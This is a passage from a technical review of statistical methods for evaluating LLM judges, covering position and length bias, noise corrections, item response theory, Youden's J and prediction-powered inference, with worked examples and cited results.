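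Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Many preference datasets fall below that threshold. Human alpha was 0.12 for preferences between generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for speech, but it was 0.28 on MultiPref, a dataset of text preferences.

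### Error or a difference in values

Whether these tests measure the right thing depends on why people disagree. Calderon and colleagues treat the annotators' collective verdict as an approximation of the correct label, so they count an individual's departure from it as error. Guerdan and colleagues separate lapses of attention from real differences in how people interpret a task, and argue that evaluations should preserve these differences. Elangovan and colleagues also warn against dismissing all uncertainty as poor labelling.

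The same judges can rank in opposite orders under the two views. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer in every pair. One judge always picks the first answer, while another picks it in 70% of its runs.

| | Always picks the majority's answer | Picks it 70% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with one annotator | 70% | 58% |
| Squared error against the preference rate | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0 |

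If the 30% are mistaken, the first judge is better because it filters out their errors. If they have different values, the second judge models the population better, even though its raw agreement is 12 points lower.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. If all doctors prefer one medical answer and all patients prefer the other, an equal mix of the two groups gives a preference rate of 0.5, the same as if nobody had a clear preference. A judge that always picks the doctors' preferred answer agrees with 50% of the sample, but with all of the doctors and none of the patients. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, judges that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while those that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated the sample.

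Omar and colleagues offer two variants of their test for researchers who want to preserve differences. One runs the test separately within each group and requires at least three labels per item from every group. The other also fails a judge that increases agreement too much, on the grounds that it hides variation among people. On the first view of disagreement, the same increase would count in the judge's favor.

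Asking people to label the same items again helps show whether they disagree because of careless errors or different values. The errors tend to change from one occasion to the next, while differences in values should persist and may correlate with group membership. Many tasks produce both kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about a poem because their tastes differ, and about a long proof because some missed a mistake, so one metric may not suit a dataset that includes both kinds of item.

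Two independent votes per pair are enough to estimate a judge's average squared error against human preference rates across a dataset, although estimating the rate for a single pair to within ten points takes about 80 votes when people split 70/30. Let q be the probability the judge gives that people prefer the first answer, p the true rate, and x and y the two votes, coded 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The product (q − x)(q − y) has an expected value of (q − p)², so its average over many pairs estimates the judge's squared error even when p is unknown for every pair. This method can't be used on datasets with only one vote per pair.

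## Separating random inconsistency from position and length bias

A judge can get a pair wrong because its verdicts vary at random from run to run, or because it consistently favors something other than quality, such as the first answer or the longer one. Raw agreement doesn't distinguish these errors, though they need different remedies. Taking the judge's most common verdict over several runs removes much of the random error but not the bias. Wei and colleagues measure the two separately.

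### Accuracy in both orders

Their procedure shows the judge each pair twice, once with the answer people chose in first position and once with it in second. This gives two versions of accuracy:

- **Both-order accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the chosen answer both times.
- **Random-order accuracy** takes one of the two verdicts at random for each pair and counts how many match the human choice. On average, it equals the mean of the accuracies in the two orders.

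Position bias is a judge's accuracy when people preferred the first answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the second. Judge One matched people on 40 of 50 pairs in each case, so its position bias is 0. Judge Two matched them on 45 of 50 pairs in the first case and 35 of 50 in the second, so its position bias is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

Suppose that both judges keep these accuracies on 100 pairs, each shown in both orders, and that position affects Judge Two only by making it more likely to choose the first answer.

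| | Judge One | Judge Two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right in both orders | 80 | 70 |
| Right only when the chosen answer is first | 0 | 20 |
| Right only when the chosen answer is second | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 10 |
| **Both-order accuracy** | **80%** | **70%** |
| **Random-order accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Position bias** | **0** | **0.20** |

Wei and colleagues prefer both-order accuracy because random-order accuracy gives a judge credit for verdicts that depend on the order. But a study that shows each pair once, in random order, estimates random-order accuracy, so that is the right figure for a judge that will be used this way. The two measures also have different chance levels. A judge that tosses a coin has a random-order accuracy of 50% and a both-order accuracy of 25%, while one that always picks the first answer has 50% and 0%.

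The share of pairs on which the order changes the verdict is twice the gap between the two accuracies. For Judge Two, this is 2 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 20%.

Position bias can also be written without any human labels. When the chosen answer is second, the judge's accuracy is 1 minus the rate at which it picks the first position, so:

position bias = 2 × (share of all verdicts that go to the first position) − 1

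Judge Two picks the first answer 60% of the time, which again gives 0.20. Researchers can therefore measure position bias on unlabelled pairs if they show each pair in both orders.

### Flipping noise and its correction

In the model that Wei and colleagues use, a judge has an underlying verdict on each input and reverses it with probability q, the flipping noise. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, meaning the accuracy of its underlying verdicts. An observed verdict matches the human choice if the underlying verdict is right and the judge keeps it, or if the underlying verdict is wrong and the judge flips it:

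observed accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = a(1 − 2q) + q

Solving for a gives the correction:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

Suppose a judge's observed accuracy is 0.78 when the chosen answer is first and 0.62 when it is second, and noise flips each verdict with probability q = 0.1. The true accuracies are (0.78 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.85 and (0.62 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.65, so the true position bias is 0.20 rather than the measured 0.16. Noise pulls both accuracies towards 0.5, which makes the bias look smaller than it is.

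Noise can also create an apparent bias if the judge flips more often in one order than in the other. With a true accuracy of 0.85 in both orders, flipping rates of 0.05 and 0.15 give observed accuracies of 0.815 and 0.745, a spurious bias of 0.07. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate the flipping rate, q, separately for each order.

They do so by running the judge five times on each input, but their published formula does not estimate q. It gives the probability that two runs disagree, which happens when exactly one of them flips, so under their own model it equals 2q(1 − q). For the judge above, the formula would return 0.18 instead of 0.1, and the corrected position bias would come out as 0.25 instead of 0.20. If d is the rate at which two runs disagree, the correct estimate is:

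q = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The mistake matters little for a stable judge. GPT-4o's runs disagreed about 3% of the time on one dataset, which inflates the estimate of its position bias by roughly 3% of its value. GPT-3.5-turbo's runs disagreed about 8% of the time, which inflates its estimate by about 10%.

### Length bias

Length bias is defined the same way, as the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy on the other pairs. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge that matches them on 54 of those 60 and on 24 of the other 40 has a length bias of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The noise correction works as before, with a separate q for each group of pairs. The metric also applies to reward models, which score each answer separately and so have no position bias.

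This metric measures bias relative to people. If people overvalue long answers and the judge does so on the same pairs, its length bias is 0, and a judge that favors long answers less than people do can get a negative value. The metric can also be nonzero when the judge and people pick the longer answer equally often. For example, a judge that matches people on 48 of the 60 pairs where they prefer the longer answer and 28 of the 40 where they prefer the shorter one picks the longer answer in 48 + 12 = 60 pairs, as often as people do, but its length bias is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

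Wei and colleagues argue that their measure of position bias is free of length bias. An answer is the same length in either position, so a preference for length produces the same verdict in both orders and cancels in the subtraction. Position bias can still affect their measure of length bias, because that measure compares two different groups of pairs, and position may affect one group more than the other. They recommend computing length bias from both-order accuracy, which removes verdicts that were right only because of the order.

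This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the order of the answers decides a judge's verdict on 10% of the pairs where people chose the longer answer and 30% of the rest, and the judge is wrong in both orders on 10% of each group. It is then right in both orders on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, so it appears to have a length bias of 0.20, although its consistent errors favour neither length. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often the judge is wrong in both orders in each group.

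### Results on summaries and helpful dialogue

Wei and colleagues applied these metrics to two datasets that researchers often use to compare training methods. TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and HH-RLHF-Helpfulness contains pairs of replies in conversations with an assistant. They drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, in five groups of 200, with no prompt repeated. People preferred the longer answer in 57.5% of the TL;DR pairs and 55.5% of the HH-RLHF-Helpfulness pairs.

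The team tested 54 judges, combining each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo with eight prompt templates for TL;DR and ten for HH-RLHF. The templates came from papers published in 2023 and 2024, and the team removed any option to declare a tie. The table shows selected results, with each template named after the first author of its paper.

| Dataset and model | Template | Both-order accuracy | Random-order accuracy | Position bias | Length bias |
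|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR, GPT-4o | Rafailov | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.022 | 0.197 |
| TL;DR, GPT-4o | Liusie | 0.632 | 0.724 | −0.154 | 0.084 |
| TL;DR, GPT-4o | Wang | 0.601 | 0.695 | 0.108 | 0.137 |
| TL;DR, GPT-4o-mini | Zheng | 0.516 | 0.667 | 0.280 | 0.544 |
| TL;DR, GPT-3.5-turbo | Chen | 0.516 | 0.652 | −0.291 | 0.085 |
| HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | Guo | 0.618 | 0.694 | −0.005 | 0.135 |
| HH-RLHF, GPT-3.5-turbo | Zeng | 0.536 | 0.654 | 0.013 | 0.531 |
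| HH-RLHF, GPT-3.5-turbo | Bai | 0.458 | 0.659 | 0.317 | 0.342 |

No judge reached a both-order accuracy of 0.70, and several fell below 0.20. Wei and colleagues conclude that precise comparisons still need human evaluators. Part of the shortfall comes from the strict metric, since the best TL;DR judge has a random-order accuracy of 0.737. Part may also come from disagreement among people, which limits how accurate any judge can be.

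The template mattered almost as much as the model, and it could reverse the direction of the position bias, as it did for GPT-4o on TL;DR. With the Chen template, GPT-3.5-turbo strongly favoured the second answer, GPT-4o favoured it slightly (−0.081), and GPT-4o-mini had almost no bias (0.010). A position bias measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model's bias with another prompt.

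Instructing judges to avoid position bias did not eliminate it. The Wang template includes such an instruction, yet with it GPT-4o had a position bias of 0.108 and GPT-3.5-turbo had one of 0.240. With the Rafailov template, which has no such instruction, the figures were 0.022 and 0.049. The templates differ in other ways too, so the instruction may not have caused the larger bias.

Judges with higher both-order accuracy had less position bias. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because better judges understand the answers better. But part of the relationship is arithmetic, because any pair on which the order decides the verdict lowers both-order accuracy. In the last two rows of the table, GPT-3.5-turbo has nearly the same random-order accuracy with the Zeng and Bai templates, but the position-biased version scores eight points lower on both-order accuracy.

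All the judges favored longer answers more than people did, and this bias was stronger on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR. The more accurate judges had less position bias but not less length bias, so length bias can go unnoticed in a judge chosen for its accuracy.

### Noise at temperature 0

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make a judge's verdicts repeatable. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, this reduced the noise but did not eliminate it. On TL;DR with the Rafailov template, two runs of GPT-4o at temperature 0 agreed about 97% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.013. At that level the correction barely matters, since a true position bias of 0.20 would be measured as 0.195.

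The correction is more useful for a weak judge at a higher temperature. At temperature 0.7, two runs of GPT-3.5-turbo agreed only about 78% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.13. With that q, a true bias of 0.20 would appear as 0.15. Wei and colleagues report that temperature has no significant effect on accuracy. That fits GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5-turbo's both-order accuracy on TL;DR fell from 0.554 at temperature 0 to 0.498 at 0.7.

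A judge can have a low q even when it only slightly favors one answer. At temperature 0, a model that gives one answer a 55% chance of being better will pick it nearly every time the same prompt is run, but a small change to the prompt may be enough to reverse the verdict.

### When flips concentrate on close pairs

The correction assumes that a judge is equally likely to flip on every pair in a given order, and that this likelihood is the same whether its underlying verdict is right or wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption needs further investigation. The first is also doubtful, because a judge probably flips less often when one answer is plainly better.

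Suppose a judge never flips on easy pairs but has a q of 0.2 on close ones, and a dataset contains equal numbers of each. The average q is 0.1, as in the earlier example, and the true accuracies are again 0.85 and 0.65.

| | Chosen answer first | Chosen answer second | Position bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True accuracy on easy pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| True accuracy on close pairs | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
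| True accuracy overall | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Observed accuracy overall | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Corrected with the average q | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.15 |

The correction recovers less than half of the missing bias because the noise is concentrated on the pairs where position matters most. Correcting easy and close pairs separately would recover all of it.

Results from Norman and colleagues, who tested the 21 judges discussed earlier, suggest that flips concentrate on difficult pairs. They ran 17 of the judges three to five times on each pair at temperature 0. Average test-retest reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, was 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but it also matched 96% of the JudgeBench labels, so those pairs were probably not hard for it. The comparison is only indirect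 evidence because the benchmarks differ in more than difficulty.

The framework also treats the human label as correct. Label errors distort the accuracies, as the previous section showed, and can distort the length bias estimate because the labels determine which group a pair belongs to. They do not affect the position bias estimate, which depends only on how often the judge picks each position.

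### Order effects that point both ways

Three quite different judges can have the same share of verdicts that change after a swap:

| | Noisy judge | Judge that favours the first answer | Judge whose lean varies by pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two runs on the same input disagree | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Verdict changes after a swap | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Position bias | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The noisy judge has a q of 0.1 and no preference for either position. The third judge favours the first answer on 9% of pairs and the second answer on another 9%, so its position preferences average to zero.

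Lin Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use three measures to distinguish random inconsistency from position bias. Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on identical input. Position consistency is how often it prefers the same answer after the two answers swap positions, and preference fairness is whether its inconsistent verdicts favour one position. They found that position bias was not due to random variation and that it depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers.

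These measures describe the judge's observed behaviour, so they need no assumption about how flips arise. But random flips still affect position consistency, so readers have to compare it with repetition stability to see how much of the inconsistency is noise. Wei and colleagues' approach gives a single corrected number on the same scale as accuracy, but that number hides order effects that point in opposite directions.

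Such effects appear to be common. With the Rafailov template on TL;DR, GPT-4o's two accuracies imply that the order changed its verdict on about 2 × (0.737 − 0.667) = 14% of pairs. Its measured noise and its position bias of 0.022 would together account for only about 5%. Most of the other 9% or so must be a mix of pairs where GPT-4o favoured the first answer and pairs where it favoured the second.

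In their proof that position bias is free of length bias, Wei and colleagues attribute some choices to flipping noise. If a judge leans towards the first position overall, they assume that noise explains every case where it picks the second position in both orders. The GPT-4o results contradict this, because such cases made up about 6% of pairs and noise would explain only about 1.5%. Position bias is still a valid average, but a value near 0 does not show that a judge ignores the order.

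### Consistent judges can be biased

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it sees the same answers in the same order. Norman and colleagues call the combination of high test-retest reliability and strong position bias the "consistency–bias paradox", although they point out that the two properties are mathematically independent. They found two clear examples among judges in production use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares them with three other judges on MT-Bench.

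| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdict changes after a swap | Position bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 0.013 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased towards one position. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable and had little overall position bias, but its verdict changed almost as often as Qwen's when the order of the responses was swapped. Anyone who chose between these two judges by test-retest reliability alone would pick the more biased one.

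It is unclear which scale the bias figures use. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first position, which is half the value Wei and colleagues would report. Only pairs whose verdict changes after a swap can move that share away from 0.5, so the bias can be at most half the proportion of such pairs. For Qwen, that limit is 0.189 / 2 = 0.095, unless the judge often declared ties. The reported 0.192 is therefore probably on the doubled scale. If so, nearly all of Qwen's order-dependent verdicts favoured the same position.

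Order mattered more on JudgeBench, where the average share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 10% to 17%. It reached 37% for Qwen and rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues cite typical rates of 25% to 50% from earlier work, including the study by Shi and colleagues. Most newer judges have lower rates, but a judge that looks stable on an easy benchmark can still depend heavily on order when the pairs are hard.

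Norman and colleagues also measured length bias, as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. It was below 0.011 for every judge, which they interpret as a sign that length bias has declined over the past two generations of models. But Wei and colleagues found clear length bias in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had correlations of 0.003 and 0.010 in Norman and colleagues' study, so newer models can't explain the difference between the results. The two studies used different datasets, prompts and definitions of length bias. The correlations are also surprisingly small, since even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers somewhat if they tend to be better. Researchers should still test for length bias on their own data.

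### Item response theory

Choi and colleagues examine judges that rate single answers, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Test designers use it to separate how able students are from how difficult the questions are. In this adaptation, each answer has a hidden quality θ, and each version of the judge's prompt has its own way of turning quality into scores:

probability of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

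Each score k has its own threshold b, the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving k or more. The discrimination a is how sharply the judge distinguishes answers around that quality. The table shows the probability that each of three hypothetical judges gives an answer at least 4 out of 5.

| Judge | θ = −0.5 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharp (a = 2, b = 0.5) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
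| Sharp but strict (a = 2, b = 1.5) | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Blunt (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 38% | 50% | 62% |

Kappa would be low for both the strict judge and the blunt one, so a researcher could not use it to tell which problem a judge has. Strictness would have little effect on correlation, but correlation would depend on both the judge's bluntness and the range of quality in the dataset. The model estimates strictness, sharpness and answer quality separately, so a researcher can tell whether to recalibrate a judge or replace it.

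To estimate these quantities, Choi and colleagues ran each judge with its original prompt and three variants. One contained typing errors, one had extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. They summarise the results in four metrics, the first two of which need no human ratings:

- **Prompt consistency** measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score varies across the four prompts. Lower is better, and the cut-off is 0.10.
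- **Marginal reliability** is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between answers instead of uncertainty in the estimates. The cut-off is 0.70.
- **The discrimination breadth ratio** takes the gap in estimated quality between the answers with the highest and lowest scores, and divides the judge's gap by the human one.
- **Wasserstein distance** measures how far the judge's distribution of estimated quality is from the human distribution.

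Choi and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and images. No model met the first two cut-offs on every criterion. On images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so the judges' scores were reliable by one measure but changed a lot in response to trivial edits. The judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores on images, compared with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 on text. The researchers infer that the judges measure the same thing as people on text, but on a different scale, and that they may be measuring something else on images.

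More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to small edits. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue was, they improved the prompt consistency score from 0.28 to 0.10 (lower is more consistent), and asking the model to reason step by step improved it further to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step made it less consistent on all five dialogue criteria.

The metrics also miss some errors. If a typo makes a judge score every answer one point lower, answers that shared a score still do, so prompt consistency doesn't change even though the pass rate could fall sharply. Researchers need to compare the thresholds to detect this. Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, so a judge that reversed the ranking of the answers could still get a perfect 0.

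Marginal reliability depends on the rating scale as well as the judge. Choi and colleagues interpret a low value as a fundamental limitation of the judge model, but several judges' values rose above 0.90 when they replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one. The lowest values, from 0.34 to 0.53, came from a yes-or-no criterion, which gives the statistical model little information about each answer.

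The hidden quality θ also measures quality only by the judge's own standard. If a judge prefers long answers under all four prompts, θ partly reflects length, and the judge can still pass both consistency tests. Item response theory therefore complements a direct test of length bias but can't replace it.

The method takes more work than calculating an agreement figure. It needs four scores for every answer, enough answers at each score level to estimate the thresholds, and a separate statistical fit for each judge and criterion. The last two metrics also need human ratings. Any substantial rewrite of the prompt requires a new analysis, since Choi and colleagues regard the rewritten prompt as a different measuring instrument.

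## What an agreement figure implies for comparing and training models

Researchers use judges to compare models, to reduce the number of human labels they need, and to train models. Raw agreement is a poor guide to how well a judge will work for any of these. Comparisons depend on the judge's true and false positive rates. The number of labels saved depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with human labels, and the results of training depend on the judge's errors among the answers it scores highest.

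### The judged gap between two models

Suppose researchers want to know which of two models gives harmful replies more often. The judge flags a share of the harmful replies (its true positive rate, or TPR) and a share of the harmless ones (its false positive rate, or FPR), so:

judged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, subtracting one judged rate from the other gives:

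judged gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and preserves the whole gap. A judge that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often has a J of 0, and a negative J reverses the order of the models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on harmful replies and on harmless replies, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

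Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same formula applies to win rates. If a judge picks the answer people prefer 80% of the time, whichever system wrote it, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A system that people prefer in 60% of pairs then appears to win only 56% of them.

In the next example, people have labelled 2,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. Two judges label the same replies and then assess two new models, whose true rates of harmful replies are 5% and 15%.

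| | Judge Seven | Judge Eight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags among the 100 harmful replies | 20 | 90 |
| Flags among the 1,900 harmless replies | 19 | 152 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 92% |
| Youden's J | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.5% | 91% |
| Judged rates of the two models | 2.0% and 3.9% | 12.1% and 20.3% |
| Judged gap (true gap: 10 points) | 1.9 points | 8.2 points |

Judge Seven is the worse choice despite its higher raw agreement. With 500 replies from each model, the gap it measures between the models is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.5 for Judge Eight. Judge Seven's raw agreement is higher because 95% of the replies are harmless and it rarely flags those.

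### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to choose judges that label single responses. They consider ordinary accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons, where the labels are naturally balanced.

They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each with a true positive rate and a false positive rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each judge labelled responses from five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They then checked whether the judge that scored best on a separate labelled set also ordered the most pairs of models correctly.

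| Metric used to choose | Picks the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both labels. The loss from using raw agreement more than doubled when violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, the choice of metric mattered more than adding labels.

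These simulations make the choice easier than usual because both rates are drawn at random, so half of the simulated judges are worse than guessing and the three candidates often differ widely. When judges are similar in quality, choosing by J can select the wrong one because J doesn't account for noise. Collot and colleagues give an example with two judges and a violation rate of 20%, in which they call Judge A the better one. The last four rows below apply their figures to two models with true rates of 15% and 25%, using 1,000 responses from each.

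| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| TPR | 25% | 20% |
| FPR | 2.5% | 0% |
| Youden's J | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Raw agreement | 83% | 84% |
| Judged rates | 5.9% and 8.1% | 3.0% and 5.0% |
| Judged gap | 2.25 points | 2.00 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.14 points | 0.88 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Judge A preserves slightly more of the gap, but its false alarms add noise, so Judge B is more likely to order the two models correctly. Phi, the correlation between the two sets of labels, reflects both effects. If people use a label at rate h and the judge at rate q:

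phi = J × √(h(1 − h) / (q(1 − q)))

Phi is 0.35 for Judge A and 0.41 for Judge B. Phi is the better guide when violations are about as common in the labelled set as in the outputs of the models being compared. If the rates are not similar, J is safer because, unlike phi, it does not change with the violation rate.

### Correcting a judged rate

Even a judge with a high J can misstate how often a behaviour occurs. Judge Eight reported 12.1% for a model whose true rate was 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation for the judged rate:

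corrected rate = (judged rate − FPR) / J

For Judge Eight, this gives (12.1 − 8) / 0.82 = 5%. Researchers estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Let p be the judged rate on n test items and θ the corrected rate. If the calibration set has m₁ items that people labelled positive and m₀ that they labelled negative:

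variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J²

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers as correct. On 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers, it has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%, with a variance of (0.00024 + 0.000225 + 0.000525) / 0.36 = 0.00275 and a 95% interval of about ±10 points. A naive interval would be 60% ± 3 points, which excludes the corrected rate. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected interval would still be about ±9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend adds small adjustments for small samples.

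When researchers can choose which items to label, the interval is shorter if they choose more items with the label that contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues start with about ten items per label, then use the judge's error rates on those to decide how to divide the remaining items between the labels.

Their simulations used the same TPR and FPR as this example, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The naive 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

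They also estimated the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits but were wide, about ±9 to ±13 points.

Anyone with human labels could also ignore the judge and average the labels directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate has lower variance than this average. If the judge is equally accurate on both labels and people use the two equally often, its accuracy has to exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the general version of this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

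### Judges that treat the models differently

The correction assumes that the TPR and FPR from the calibration set also apply to the model under evaluation. They may not if the judge favours its own answers or those of related models. Suppose Model R and Model S each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge has a TPR of 0.9 on both, but its FPR is 0.1 on Model R and 0.3 on Model S, whose mistakes resemble the judge's own.

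| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judged rate | 58% | 66% |
| Corrected with Model R's error rates | 60% | 70% |

The correction divides the gap by J, which is 0.8 here, so the false gap grows from 8 to 10 points. If J were 0.2, the correction would multiply any such error by five.

Judges can even completely reverse a ranking of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this happens when a judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers and every model it marks is right wherever the judge is. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One model gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the 80 plus 15 more. The judge marks the first model's 15 mistakes as correct because they match its own, so it gives that model 95 points. It gives the second model, whose true score is 95,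 only 85.

High agreement does not rule out such errors. A judge with 90% agreement can misstate one model's score by up to 10 points, as an earlier section showed. Dorner and colleagues point out that the errors can go in opposite directions for two models, so 90% agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true gap exceeds 20 points.

Fiedler studied a real case with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large was the judge. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

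| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, barely better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Gemma 3 behind in biology, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't explain the result.

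Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if J clearly differs between models. But equal values of J don't guarantee equal error rates. If a judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 on one model, and 0.9 and 0.2 on another, J is 0.7 for both. The judge is more lenient towards the second model, whose judged rate will be 10 points higher at the same true rate. Researchers should therefore compare TPR and FPR directly, both of which are on Fiedler's reporting checklist. In the maths example, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead.

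Error rates can also vary within one model's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the TPR and FPR into the estimation and includes a version that lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### How much a judge adds to human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the judge. But if people labelled a random sample of the test items, their labels also estimate the true rate directly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information:

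combined estimate = human rate + λ × (judged rate on unlabelled items − judged rate on labelled items)

The term in brackets shows whether, by the judge's ratings, the labelled sample happened to contain too few or too many positive items. Basic PPI sets λ to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance.

Suppose people label 200 replies and call 30% of them harmful. The judge flags 35% of the same replies and 40% of 20,000 others, so the sample probably contained too few harmful replies. If the correlation r between the judge's labels and people's is 0.6, the best λ is about 0.57, and the combined estimate is 30 + 0.57 × (40 − 35) = 32.9%.

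With a very large number of judge verdicts, the judged rate on unlabelled items is almost exact. The remaining variance is that of (human label − λ × judge's label), divided by the number of human labels. The best λ is then the slope of a regression of human labels on the judge's labels, which leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance in human labels unexplained. Each human label is therefore worth

1 / (1 − r²)

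labels without a judge. At r = 0.6, the 200 labels are worth about 312, and the margin of error falls from ±6.4 to ±5.1 points.

If the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same random sample, each label is worth only r² / (1 − r²). This follows from the variance formula above when n is very large. The second column below gives the raw agreement that produces each correlation when the judge and people each use the two labels equally often.

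| Correlation r | Raw agreement | Worth of a label, Rogan–Gladen | Worth of a label, PPI++ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.71 | 85% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 4.26 | 5.26 |
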